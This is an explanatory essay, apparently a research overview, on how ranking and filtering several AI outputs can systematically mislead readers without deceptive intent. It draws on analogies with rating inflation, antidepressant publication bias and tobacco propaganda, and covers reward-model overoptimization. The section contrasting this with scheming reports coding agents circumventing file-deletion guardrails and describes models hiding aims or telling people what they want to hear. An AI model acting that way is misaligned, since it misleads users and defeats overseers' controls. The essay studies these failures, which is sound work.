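# How selecting among AI outputs can mislead when no single model call intends it

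## What it means for a pipeline to mislead when no model call intends it

A multi-call pipeline is a program that sends several requests to an AI model, scores or checks the outputs, and passes on only some of them. Developers build such programs because a model's outputs vary in quality, and the best of several attempts is usually better than the first. The selection also affects what the reader comes to believe. If false or one-sided outputs tend to score well, they will make up a larger share of what the reader sees than of what the model produces. This can happen even when no request asked for a misleading text and no output came from an attempt to mislead.

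### A progress report drafted eight times

Suppose a company uses a program to write the weekly progress report on a software project. The program gives a language model the project's records (open tasks, test logs and engineers' messages) and asks for one page on how far the work has come. It makes this request eight times. Each request, together with the model's output, is a *call*. The eight reports are *candidates*, outputs that the program may or may not pass on, and together they form the *candidate pool*.

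The candidates differ even though the eight requests are identical. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates this into two steps. The text so far determines the model's score for every possible next token. A selection rule then either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. With random draws, one report may open with the finished login page and another with the failing payment tests, and each continues from there.

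An *evaluator* then scores the candidates. In this company, the evaluator is a second language model prompted to give high marks to clear, well-organised and useful reports. Other pipelines use software tests, a person, or a *reward model*, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. The project manager receives the report with the highest score, and nobody reads the other seven. This procedure is called *ranking*, or best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates.

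*Filtering* means discarding candidates that fail a check. *Retrying* means making new calls until a candidate passes the check or the program reaches a limit, such as ten attempts. The company might add a script that discards any report in which a claim lacks a task number. The script can confirm only that a number is present, so it would accept a report that describes the payment module as finished but cites a task on which the engineers are still working. Such a report is a *false acceptance*, a candidate that passes the check although it lacks what the check should establish. The *base rate* of a property is how often an output has it before any selection. If two reports in a hundred wrongly describe the payment module as finished, the base rate of that error is 2 per cent.

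Many pipelines combine these steps. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) describe a typical one in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. It samples several responses, rejects those that a safety model classifies as unsafe, and ranks the rest with a reward model.

Commercial products already work in related ways. The code editor Cursor can run up to eight agents (models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps) in parallel on a single prompt, according to Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog*. In December 2025, version 2.2 added an automatic judge that evaluates each solution once all the agents have finished, "picks a winner" and explains the choice in a comment. According to a reply in the announcement's discussion thread, the judge analyses the logic of each solution and checks it against the existing code, but does not specifically optimise for code size, style or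 cost.

Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* explains that Deep Think mode generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering. This is looser than ranking, since the answer may draw on several attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computation when answering. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but it tests Pro separately in certain cases because the setting could materially affect the risks.

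Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes a fuller description of the selection step from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers sampled several independent thought processes and chose one without knowing the true answer, by taking a majority vote, asking a second model to check the work, or using a learned scoring function. Anthropic presented this as an experiment, not a product feature.

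### Three ways in which innocent candidates mislead

An *innocent output* is one from a model call that did not aim to mislead. It may be true, mistaken or unrepresentative. Selection can turn a pool of innocent outputs into a misleading result in three ways, and the progress report can illustrate each.

A pipeline may pick a rare mistake because the mistake scores well. Suppose that 2 per cent of the reports wrongly describe the payment module as finished because the model misread a log. The evaluator has no access to the log, and a report that the module is finished reads as clearer and more useful than one describing a confusing set of failing tests. If the mistaken report always gets the top score when it is in the pool, the manager receives it whenever at least one of the eight calls produces it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single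 call.

A pipeline can mislead even when its evaluator is accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, one of which is unsafe but passes the safety filter and outscores the other. If the model produces the unsafe output with probability ε, a pipeline that selects from N samples returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which rises with N. The average errors of the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero as ε does, so both could do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. The paper is about unsafe outputs, not false beliefs, but the same calculation holds for any rare defect that reliably scores well.

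Selection can also mislead when every candidate is an honest but noisy estimate. Suppose the project is 60 per cent complete, and eight calls each estimate this figure from incomplete records. The estimates are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the evaluator gives higher marks to reports that show more progress, the manager sees the highest of the eight estimates, which on average is about 67 per cent. The call that produced this figure did nothing wrong, and the figure would have been a fair estimate if it had been the only one. The manager is misled because she takes it for a typical estimate, not knowing that it is the highest of eight. The average of all eight would have been a much better estimate.

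In the remaining case, every statement is true, but the selected statements together give a false picture. Suppose a project has ten components, five on schedule and five late, and each report has room to describe three, which the model picks more or less at random. One in twelve possible sets of three contains only components that are on schedule. A pool of eight reports includes at least one with such a set about half the time, and an evaluator that rewards an encouraging and coherent story will give that report the top score. The manager then reads three accurate paragraphs about components that are on schedule and concludes that the whole project is, although half of it is late.

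The three cases call for different precautions. Someone who checked the chosen report against the logs would catch the false sentence about the payment module, but the same check would turn up nothing to correct in the report on three components that were on time. They could fault the 67 per cent only by making a better estimate or by looking at the other seven.

### What the claim requires

The claim under study is that a pipeline can regularly cause false beliefs through how it selects among outputs, even though none of its model calls aims to do so. This can happen only when the candidate outputs vary, the score favours misleading candidates over accurate ones, and the recipient neither sees the selection nor corrects for it.

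If the program always took the highest-scoring token, the eight reports would be identical and there would be nothing to select. Shkolnikov's experiments give an idea of how much the rule for selecting tokens matters. He gave two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked a question about it, such as whether the log contained more than five. The sampling rule allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 test situations for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those situations about one sampled answer in five was false, and false answers appeared even where the model scored the true answer higher. In the other situations the rule excluded the false answer before the draw, so repeating the call would never have added it to a candidate pool.

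For selection to mislead, the score has to favour misleading reports over accurate ones. A program that passed on one of the eight reports at random would deliver the false payment claim at its base rate of 2 per cent, and an evaluator with access to the test logs would lower that rate. Selection helped in a small test in *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025), which asked models simple factual questions and then tempted them to change a correct answer, for example by claiming that many people believed something else. With one sampling setting, Llama 3.1 8B kept its correct answer in 83 per cent of cases. When Yang sampled five completions and ranked them by agreement with the model's original answer, the figure was 88 per cent, while two other models hardly changed. The evaluator's task was easy because Yang counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the ranking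 compared completions with the right answer. A judge of progress reports usually has no known correct answer to compare them with.

Shkolnikov also took the choice between answers away from the model. An external random selector, with no access to the truth or to the recipient, returned either a fixed true answer or a fixed false one. It returned the false answer about 53 per cent of the time, although the model preferred the true answer in most situations. A component outside the model can therefore determine which answer the reader receives. But 53 per cent is roughly what a coin toss would give, so it is not evidence of a bias towards falsehood. The claim about pipelines depends on such a bias, which in the progress report comes from an evaluator that scores good news highly.

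The last condition concerns the manager. If she knows that she is reading the most favourable of eight estimates, and roughly how much they vary, she can subtract seven points from the 67 per cent. She can also ask to see all eight. OpenAI's coding agent Codex offers something close to this. According to the announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, it produces several responses to one task and the user picks among them. Cursor's judge is an intermediate case, because it recommends one of several runs that the user has launched. Users who have access to the other runs may not study them, and one user in Cursor's thread complained that comparing the agents' work is difficult for a human reviewer.

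### How this differs from scheming

Much of the research on deceptive AI concerns *scheming*, in which a model itself hides an aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, divides scheming into misalignment, where a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers, and covertness, where the system conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. Its examples include coding agents that circumvented guardrails against deleting files, causing the loss of important files.

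The pipeline in the running example can mislead without any intent to deceive. All eight calls were attempts at a good report, though in one the model misread a log. A scheming model, by contrast, might describe the payment module as finished to stop anyone from inspecting code it had sabotaged.

In a thought experiment of Shkolnikov's, two coin flips control a system. The first determines whether it trades on insider information, and the second whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of runs the system trades and does not admit it. Nothing in the coins selects the inaccurate report for its effect on the user, though the result looks like deceit. We can extend his example by adding an evaluator. Suppose a program flips the pair of coins eight times and keeps the run with the best combination of trading profit and a clean compliance report. In about 90 per cent of cases, at least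 one of the eight runs combines a trade with a failure to admit it, and the program keeps such a run. Selection therefore misleads the user far more often than a single run would, although the coins have not changed.

Several writers have described a related effect in training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system trained to be helpful that learns from approval ratings to tell people what they want to hear. No component has deception as its purpose, but the ratings reward it. *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that a model can mislead people without thinking about how to deceive them, because selection pressure has already shaped its behavior to mislead. A summary on the page of *Deep deceptiveness*, an earlier treatment of the idea, likewise rejects the view that deceptiveness is "a simple property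 of thoughts".

In these arguments, as in the pipeline case, removing deceptive intentions does not remove the reward for deceptive results. But selection during training changes the model, so a single output may mislead afterwards even if nothing selects it. Ranking eight reports leaves the model unchanged, so if the company switched off the evaluator, the false payment claim would again appear at its base rate.

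Yang offers another explanation that does not require hidden aims. What looks like coherent scheming may be an accumulation of small slips, in which a model's output departs from a judgement it gave earlier. Yang suggests that systems of several models could inherit or amplify such slips, but his experiments cover only single models, and he leaves multi-model systems to future work.

*System-level deception*, in the working sense used here, occurs when a pipeline regularly causes false beliefs because its selection favours outputs that cause them, whether or not any model call intends to mislead. This excludes a single unlucky report, because the effect must be regular, and a pipeline that only passes on the model's errors at their base rate, because selection must contribute to the effect. Whether "deception" is the right word is disputed. A behavioural definition by Park and colleagues,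 which Shkolnikov discusses, requires only the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Shkolnikov finds that definition too coarse for explaining mechanisms and reserves "deceit" for cases with an intent to mislead.

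## How human institutions mislead by selecting honest reports

Human institutions produced the same effect well before AI pipelines existed. When a company, a journal or a funding body decides which of many reports an audience will see, the audience can end up with a false belief even if everyone who wrote a report was honest. Economists, medical researchers and philosophers of science have studied several such cases. In one, the testing of antidepressants, a regulator kept a nearly complete record of the results, including those never published in journals.

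### Ratings shopping

A company that sells debt to investors usually pays a rating agency to judge how safe the debt is, but it can go to more than one agency. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, model an issuer that obtains several ratings, discloses only the most favourable, and then auctions the asset.

Suppose three agencies rate the same bond and only the highest rating is published. Each agency makes an honest, independent error of one point, upwards or downwards with equal odds, so each is right on average. All three err downwards in one case out of eight. In the other seven, the published rating is one point too high, so its mean error is 7/8 − 1/8, or +0.75. With five agencies it would be about +0.94 (the section on ranking gives the general formula). An auditor who examined all of one agency's ratings, published or not, would find no bias.

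The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors were a tenth of a point instead of a whole point, the published rating would be too high by only 0.075 on average, and the issuer would gain little from shopping around. Skreta and Veldkamp's central argument is that shopping becomes worthwhile when assets are complex enough for their ratings to differ substantially, since ratings of simple assets are similar. In a plain-language account of the paper, they use this to explain when ratings inflation arose before the financial crisis. Issuers had paid for their ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain the timing, but assets had recently become more complex. This theoretical argument establishes that honest agencies and a selective issuer are enough to inflate ratings, but not how much of the actual inflation arose this way.

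The issuer chooses which rating to publish, and it wants a high price. It need not intend to mislead investors, and it may sincerely think the most generous agency understood the asset best. An investor who knew about all three ratings could correct for the selection, as the project manager could. But a single published rating looks the same whether the issuer asked one agency or three, so the investor would have to learn about the other two from another source.

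### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in the journals

Medical journals have long preferred studies that find an effect. *In the Literature* (2009), a column in an American medical ethics journal, recounts the worst case, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described in 1979. In this scenario, researchers test many treatments that do not work. By chance, 5 per cent of the tests give a positive result and are published, while the other 95 per cent stay in file drawers. Every published paper accurately reports what its authors observed, even though all the treatments in the literature are useless.

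Rosenthal had few ways to find out how many studies had gone unpublished. For drugs sold in the United States, researchers can check, because a company seeking approval must report the results of all its later-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used these reports in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They searched the literature for articles matching 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, and found none for 31 per cent of the trials.

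Whether a trial was published depended heavily on its result. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 remained unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive outcome. A doctor who read all the articles would have found 94 per cent of the trials positive, whereas the FDA judged 51 per cent positive. Turner and his colleagues also compared effect sizes, which express a drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations. The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, gives an effect size of 0.31 from the FDA's data and 0.41 from the journals, an inflation of 32 per cent. The inflation ranged from 11 to 69 per cent for individual drugs.

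Selection explains only part of the gap between 51 and 94 per cent. If every article on the 51 published trials had agreed with the FDA, 37 of them, or 73 per cent, would have been positive. The rest of the rise came from the 11 articles that presented negative or questionable results as positive. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, which added 31 newer trials to the original 74, explains how such articles come about. In that larger set, authors turned ten negative trials into positive ones by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or by replacing the primary outcome, which the trial had been designed to measure, with a secondary one, so those reports were not innocent in the sense used here.

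The drug vilazodone is a purer example of selection. In a follow-up to the 2008 paper, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) list seven trials of the drug, of which the FDA judged two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals. A doctor searching the literature would have found those two, with 877 patients, and no sign of the five negative trials, which had enrolled 2,050. Even if both articles were accurate in every detail, they could have left that doctor badly mistaken about how reliably the drug had beaten placebo.

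Turner told the science journalist Sharon Begley that he could not tell who had done the selecting, the companies by not submitting their negative studies or the journals by rejecting them. Begley thought this too kind to the companies, since almost any study can get published in some minor journal. A company that withholds a failed trial has a commercial interest in the drug's reputation, while an editor who rejects the same trial may simply find it dull, but readers get the same picture of the evidence in both cases.

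A determined reader could have found the unselected results in the FDA's reviews, but someone who relied on journals had no such check. The word "unpublished" also needs care. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the 74 trials, counted 32 that had no article of their own but found 23 of these in articles that combined several trials. Only 12 per cent of such pooled articles examined the original question of whether the drug worked better than placebo, so a negative trial could be included in a published article without its own result being reported.

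When Turner and his colleagues used all the data, they still found each of the 12 drugs superior to placebo, Psychiatric News reported. Journal readers were right that the drugs had a benefit, but they were wrong about how large and consistent it was.

Reporting has since improved. For four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that journal articles agreed with the FDA's verdict for 7 of 15 negative trials, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. Effect-size inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In the meantime, journals and lawmakers had begun requiring researchers to register trials in advance and report their results. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of those rules, because it covers few drugs and the newer trials were also about three times as large.

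### Passing on other scientists' results

The tobacco industry selected from research it had not produced. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to smoking. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) use a computer simulation to test whether such a campaign could succeed if every study were genuine and every reader reasoned well.

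The simulated scientists choose between two options, pictured here as medical treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new and works slightly more than half the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either slightly above or slightly below one half. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who think B is better try it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

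Policymakers in the simulation run no tests. They begin sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and update by the same rule. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and shows every policymaker only those in which B did badly. It does not fabricate results or influence the scientists. Under many settings, the scientists still become almost certain that B is better while the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse.

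If 20 scientists each try treatment B ten times a round, and B works 55 per cent of the time, the average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures. A policymaker who hears from ten of the scientists receives about ten more successes than failures each round. But by chance, about 26 per cent of studies have more failures than successes, by three on average. The propagandist can pass her about five of these a round, with a combined surplus of about 16 failures. Under Bayes' rule, a failure lowers her odds on B by the same factor by which a success raises them, so on balance each round pushes her towards the wrong answer. She would need to hear from about 16 of the 20 scientists for the successes to balance the failures.

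In this calculation, an unfavourable study can reach her twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allow this deliberately because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, but the results were qualitatively similar. Removing it from the calculation above would lower the break-even point to about nine scientists.

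The propagandist needs misleading results to forward, and small studies produce them more often. If each scientist tried B a hundred times a round instead of ten, only about 13 per cent of the studies would have more failures than successes, and with a thousand tries, fewer than one in a thousand would. Adding scientists can mislead policymakers more if they still listen to the same number of scientists, because they miss most of the newcomers' accurate results while the propagandist forwards every misleading one.

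Weatherall and colleagues also simulate a propagandist that pays for its own research. It uses the same methods as the scientists but publishes only the studies that go against B, and it does best by making them as small as possible. If it could treat 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the roughly 450 in which B failed, which would make it look as if B never worked. Forwarding other people's results costs less and is often more effective, particularly when the scientific community is large and its studies are small.

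Both propagandists mean to mislead. To test selection without that intention, Weatherall and colleagues replaced them with a journalist who tries to be fair and is the policymakers' only source. In each round the journalist reports one result that favours A and one that favours B, a rule comparable to the Fairness Doctrine that applied to American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and under many settings much more slowly. So a selector with no preference between the theories can distort belief, though in these runs it only delayed the right conclusion.

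A policymaker's chance of detecting the selection depends on her other sources. She sees only genuine studies, so checking them one at a time would not reveal it. Weatherall and colleagues suggest hearing from as many scientists as possible and comparing one source's statistics with those of the others, since a source whose studies always point the same way stands out. They base their claim that the industry's campaign delayed regulation on the historical record, and use their simulation to explain how the campaign could have worked.

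### Choosing the researchers

People can also influence what the public reads by choosing who writes the reports. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat. Cardiologists prescribed the drugs widely because they believed that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of dying. The drugs are estimated to have caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

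Cardiologists had disagreed about how to test such drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which is expensive and takes years. Others, among them Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Pharmaceutical companies funded researchers in the second group. The money helped them publish many papers, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA advisory panels. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he began working with industry, and the companies had funded him because he already held them.

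Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to rule out the possibility that the money had unconsciously influenced the scientists. Twenty researchers compare a harmful drug with no treatment, using methods that differ in how favourable they make the drug look. A company gives extra resources to researchers whose methods favour the drug beyond some threshold. These researchers run more trials, so their results have more influence on their colleagues, and newcomers to the field are more likely to copy the methods of productive researchers. Funding cannot change any simulated researcher's method. Even so, small amounts of funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger amounts made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had nothing to select between and the effect disappeared.

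The argument holds even if the companies that selected researchers for favourable results did not know or suspect that the drugs were dangerous. A public funder with no interest in the drug can also add to the harm. In the simulation, a science agency that rewarded the most productive researchers made the community less accurate, because industry money had helped to make those researchers productive. The agency helped only when it disregarded industry-funded work in assessing applicants.

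A physician reading the published studies at the time could have seen that they measured heartbeats and not survival. Investigating the authors would have helped her little, since on Holman and Bruner's account industry funding can bias a community without corrupting any individual. There were also no unpublished studies for her to uncover. The evidence she most needed, long-term trials that counted deaths, was scarce because few people had paid to produce it.

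*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models selection among laboratories without a company doing the choosing. In the model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. The laboratories never cheat, but they differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. This effort takes time, and journals accept new positive findings but not new negative ones. Every so often, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a new one, which inherits the successful laboratory's methods with small random changes.

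In the model, less careful laboratories have an advantage because they publish more positive findings. A laboratory in the starting population detects 80 per cent of true effects and wrongly reports an effect for 5 per cent of false hypotheses. Because false hypotheses are nine times as common as true ones, 36 per cent of its positive findings are false. A laboratory that makes the lowest possible effort but detects the same share of true effects wrongly reports an effect for 67 per cent of false hypotheses. It also works faster, and in the same time it publishes almost nine times as many positive findings, of which 88 per cent are false. In the simulations, these low-effort laboratories took over, although no laboratory decided to lower its standards.

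Smaldino and McElreath tried to stop the decline by having the laboratories in their model repeat one another's work, with a penalty for a failed replication equal to a hundred times the value of the original finding. Effort still declined. Even when half of all studies were replications, it fell more slowly but still reached the minimum. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model independently and found a programming error that had kept replication from evolving as described. In the corrected version, laboratories for a time did almost nothing but careless replications, then returned to equally careless new research. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction that leaves their conclusions unchanged.

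The evidence from real science is weaker than the logic of the model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect that really existed, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated calls for larger samples. This fits their explanation, but scientists who deliberately cut corners to advance their careers would produce the same pattern. Hiring committees and journals select for productive scientists and interesting findings, without intending to fill the literature with errors. Readers usually can't see how carefully a study was done, and peer reviewers find it very hard to judge how likely a method is to produce false positives.

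### What carries over to model calls

The bond issuer is like the evaluator that favoured the highest of eight progress estimates. An evaluator that merely prefers balanced reports is more like the fair-minded journalist, and it too can distort what the reader believes. The simulated policymakers also illustrate a risk of generating more candidates. If the reader still sees only one or two, the extra calls mainly give the evaluator more unusual outputs to choose from. The distortion in the antidepressant case was discovered because the FDA had results that the journals did not publish. A pipeline can easily keep its rejected candidates so that a similar comparison is possible.

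The comparison is limited because people learn what others reward. A researcher who has seen journals reject a negative trial can write up the next one more favourably, and a rating agency that loses customers can become more generous. Something like this may explain the 11 antidepressant articles that presented negative or questionable trials as positive, although the figures don't show motives. A model call without memory or feedback cannot adapt in this way, since ranking leaves the model unchanged. A pipeline of such calls could reproduce the rise from 51 to 73 per cent, which came from selection alone, but not the further rise to 94. This changes once a developer puts earlier scores into the prompt or trains the model on the winning outputs. The pipeline is then more like the laboratories, where whatever succeeded in one generation shaped the methods of the next.

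## Ranking: what choosing the best-scored output does

Ranking, or best-of-N, selects the highest-scoring of N candidates. All N calls make the same request, so the candidates are independent draws from one distribution. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score wouldn't change which candidate is selected.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to simplify the analysis by replacing each score with its percentile among all the outputs the model might produce for the request, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single output is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The winner of a ranking falls below percentile u only if all N candidates do, which has probability uᴺ. With 16 candidates, the winner comes from the highest-scoring tenth of outputs 81 per cent of the time. The effect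 of ranking on quality therefore depends on how good the highest-scoring outputs are.

### Rare outputs become common

If 2 per cent of a model's drafts contain overclaims like the false one about the payment module, and these drafts always score highest, the draft selected from N candidates overclaims with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ. That is 28 per cent for 16 candidates and 73 per cent for 64.

If a property has base rate p, the output selected from N candidates has it with probability at most Np. This is because the selected output can have the property only if at least one candidate does, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the N separate chances. In the example, the limit is 32 per cent for 16 candidates, close to the actual 28 per cent. For 64 candidates, the limit is above 100 per cent, so it is uninformative.

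The limit holds for every evaluator, even one built to pick the worst candidate. Ranking cannot introduce a defect that the model never produces. If a defect occurs in one draft in 10,000, ranking 64 drafts can raise its frequency to at most 0.64 per cent, and it would take about 7,000 drafts to raise it to 50 per cent.

The same arithmetic explains why developers use ranking. If 2 per cent of a model's solutions to a mathematics problem are correct and the evaluator always recognises a correct one, choosing the best-scored of 64 attempts raises the success rate from 2 to 73 per cent.

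Most properties don't guarantee the highest or the lowest score. If overclaiming had no relation to the score, the selected draft would overclaim 2 per cent of the time for any number of candidates. If overclaiming drafts always scored lowest, one would be selected only when every candidate overclaimed, which would happen once in 2,500 times with two candidates. In an intermediate case, all the overclaiming drafts might score in the top tenth, mixed evenly with accurate ones. They would make up a fifth of that tenth, so the selected draft would overclaim 16 per cent of the time with 16 candidates, and never more than 20 per cent of the time however many candidates were added.

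### Honest noise becomes bias

Ranking also distorts numbers even when no candidate is defective. If a single estimate has probability F(x) of being at or below x, the highest of N independent estimates has probability F(x)ᴺ. The rating agencies described earlier all err downwards with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the highest of N ratings is too high by 1 − 2/2ᴺ points on average.

When the errors are normally distributed, the highest of N unbiased estimates exceeds the truth by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two estimates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. As N grows, this bias increases much more slowly than the frequency of a rare output. For the progress estimates described earlier, the highest of ten would be about 8 percentage points too high, and the highest of a hundred about 12.5.

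Decision analysts studied this problem long before language models existed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, consider an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. In one example, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the analyst expects to gain 0.85 but gains nothing. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to this paper.

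The disappointment is smaller when the alternatives differ in true quality. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected a simulation error behind some of their figures, but this pattern still held. For two alternatives with the same noise, the expected disappointment is 0.56 if they are equally good and 0.21 if one is better by two standard deviations. In the second case, the better alternative usually scores higher despite the noise, so a high score is less often due to luck.

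Ranking was particularly unsuited to the eight progress estimates because they all measured the same quantity, so choosing the highest one added bias and gained nothing. Candidates such as essays or solutions do differ in quality, so ranking them brings a real improvement, but it also inflates the score. Suppose that quality varies between candidates with a standard deviation of one, and that the score equals quality plus independent noise with the same standard deviation, both normally distributed. The best-scored of 16 candidates then scores about 2.5 above the average candidate, while its quality is about 1.25 above average. The reader gets a better text on average than a single call would produce, but anyone who takes the score at face value will expect twice the actual improvement.

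Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the 16-candidate example, this halves each score's distance from the average. The adjustment corrects the expected overestimate in the winning score, but the same candidate still wins because every score is adjusted in the same proportion. When some candidates' scores are noisier than others', the adjustment moves the noisier ones more, and a different candidate may win.

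### How quality can rise and then fall

If quality and noise are normally distributed, the winner's quality keeps rising on average with the number of candidates, N, however noisy the score. The optimizer's curse therefore explains why the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests, but not why adding candidates would lower its quality. That happens only if the outputs with the very highest scores are worse on average than those with somewhat lower scores.

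This can happen with an evaluator that is usually right. Suppose again that 2 per cent of drafts overclaim. The evaluator gives nine in ten of these the lowest scores, but gives the tenth the highest. With two candidates, the selected draft overclaims only about 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draft. With ten candidates the rate is back at 2 per cent, and with 64 it is 12 per cent. Overclaims with the lowest scores are almost never selected, but a larger pool is more likely to contain one with the highest score.

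Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They use *overoptimization* for the point at which further selection on an imperfect score begins to harm the quality the score is meant to measure. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then selected outputs with a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

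To compare methods, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard a method selects. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from that of unselected ones. For ranking, it follows from the percentiles. The winner falls below percentile u with probability uᴺ, so selection makes an output at percentile u more likely by a factor of N × uᴺ⁻¹. This factor is N at the very top and close to zero near the bottom. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor among selected outputs. The logarithm of the winner's percentile averages −1/N, so the result is

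log N − (N−1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm and ties between candidates are rare enough to ignore. The distance is 0 for one candidate, 1.8 for 16, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512.

The formula does not depend on the evaluator. Picking the most accurate of 16 reports moves the distribution as far as picking the longest, though in a different direction. The distance therefore measures how strong the selection is, not whether it helps.

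Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score well, produced less improvement and less overoptimization than ranking at the same distance. Larger generating models gained less from selection because their outputs were better to begin with, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models. The curves varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the gold score was predictable.

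More training data for the evaluator helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports on proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of outputs. The largest improvement in gold reward that selection could achieve followed the curve a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. If the curve held beyond the tested range, repeating the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons.

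Gold reward models make such experiments practical, but they are still only models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead used questions with known answers. They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer each question up to 512 times and ranked the answers with a reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual answers. A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, and a larger pool contains more answers unlike them, some of which score highly because of their formatting or other surface features.

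Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "inevitable" in their abstract, but their theorem allows four patterns as the number of candidates grows: quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, if outputs are correct only when they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top thousandth, accuracy is 40 per cent for one candidate, 61 per cent for three, 5 per cent for 45 and 63 per cent for a thousand. It rises, falls and rises again, which fits none of the four patterns. The theorem does hold if the quality of outputs changes direction no more than once as their score rises.

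### The competition between correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains in more detail when accuracy keeps rising and when it starts to fall on questions with right and wrong answers. It treats ranking as a competition between the correct and incorrect answers in a pool of N. Ranking succeeds only if the highest-scored correct answer scores above the highest-scored incorrect one.

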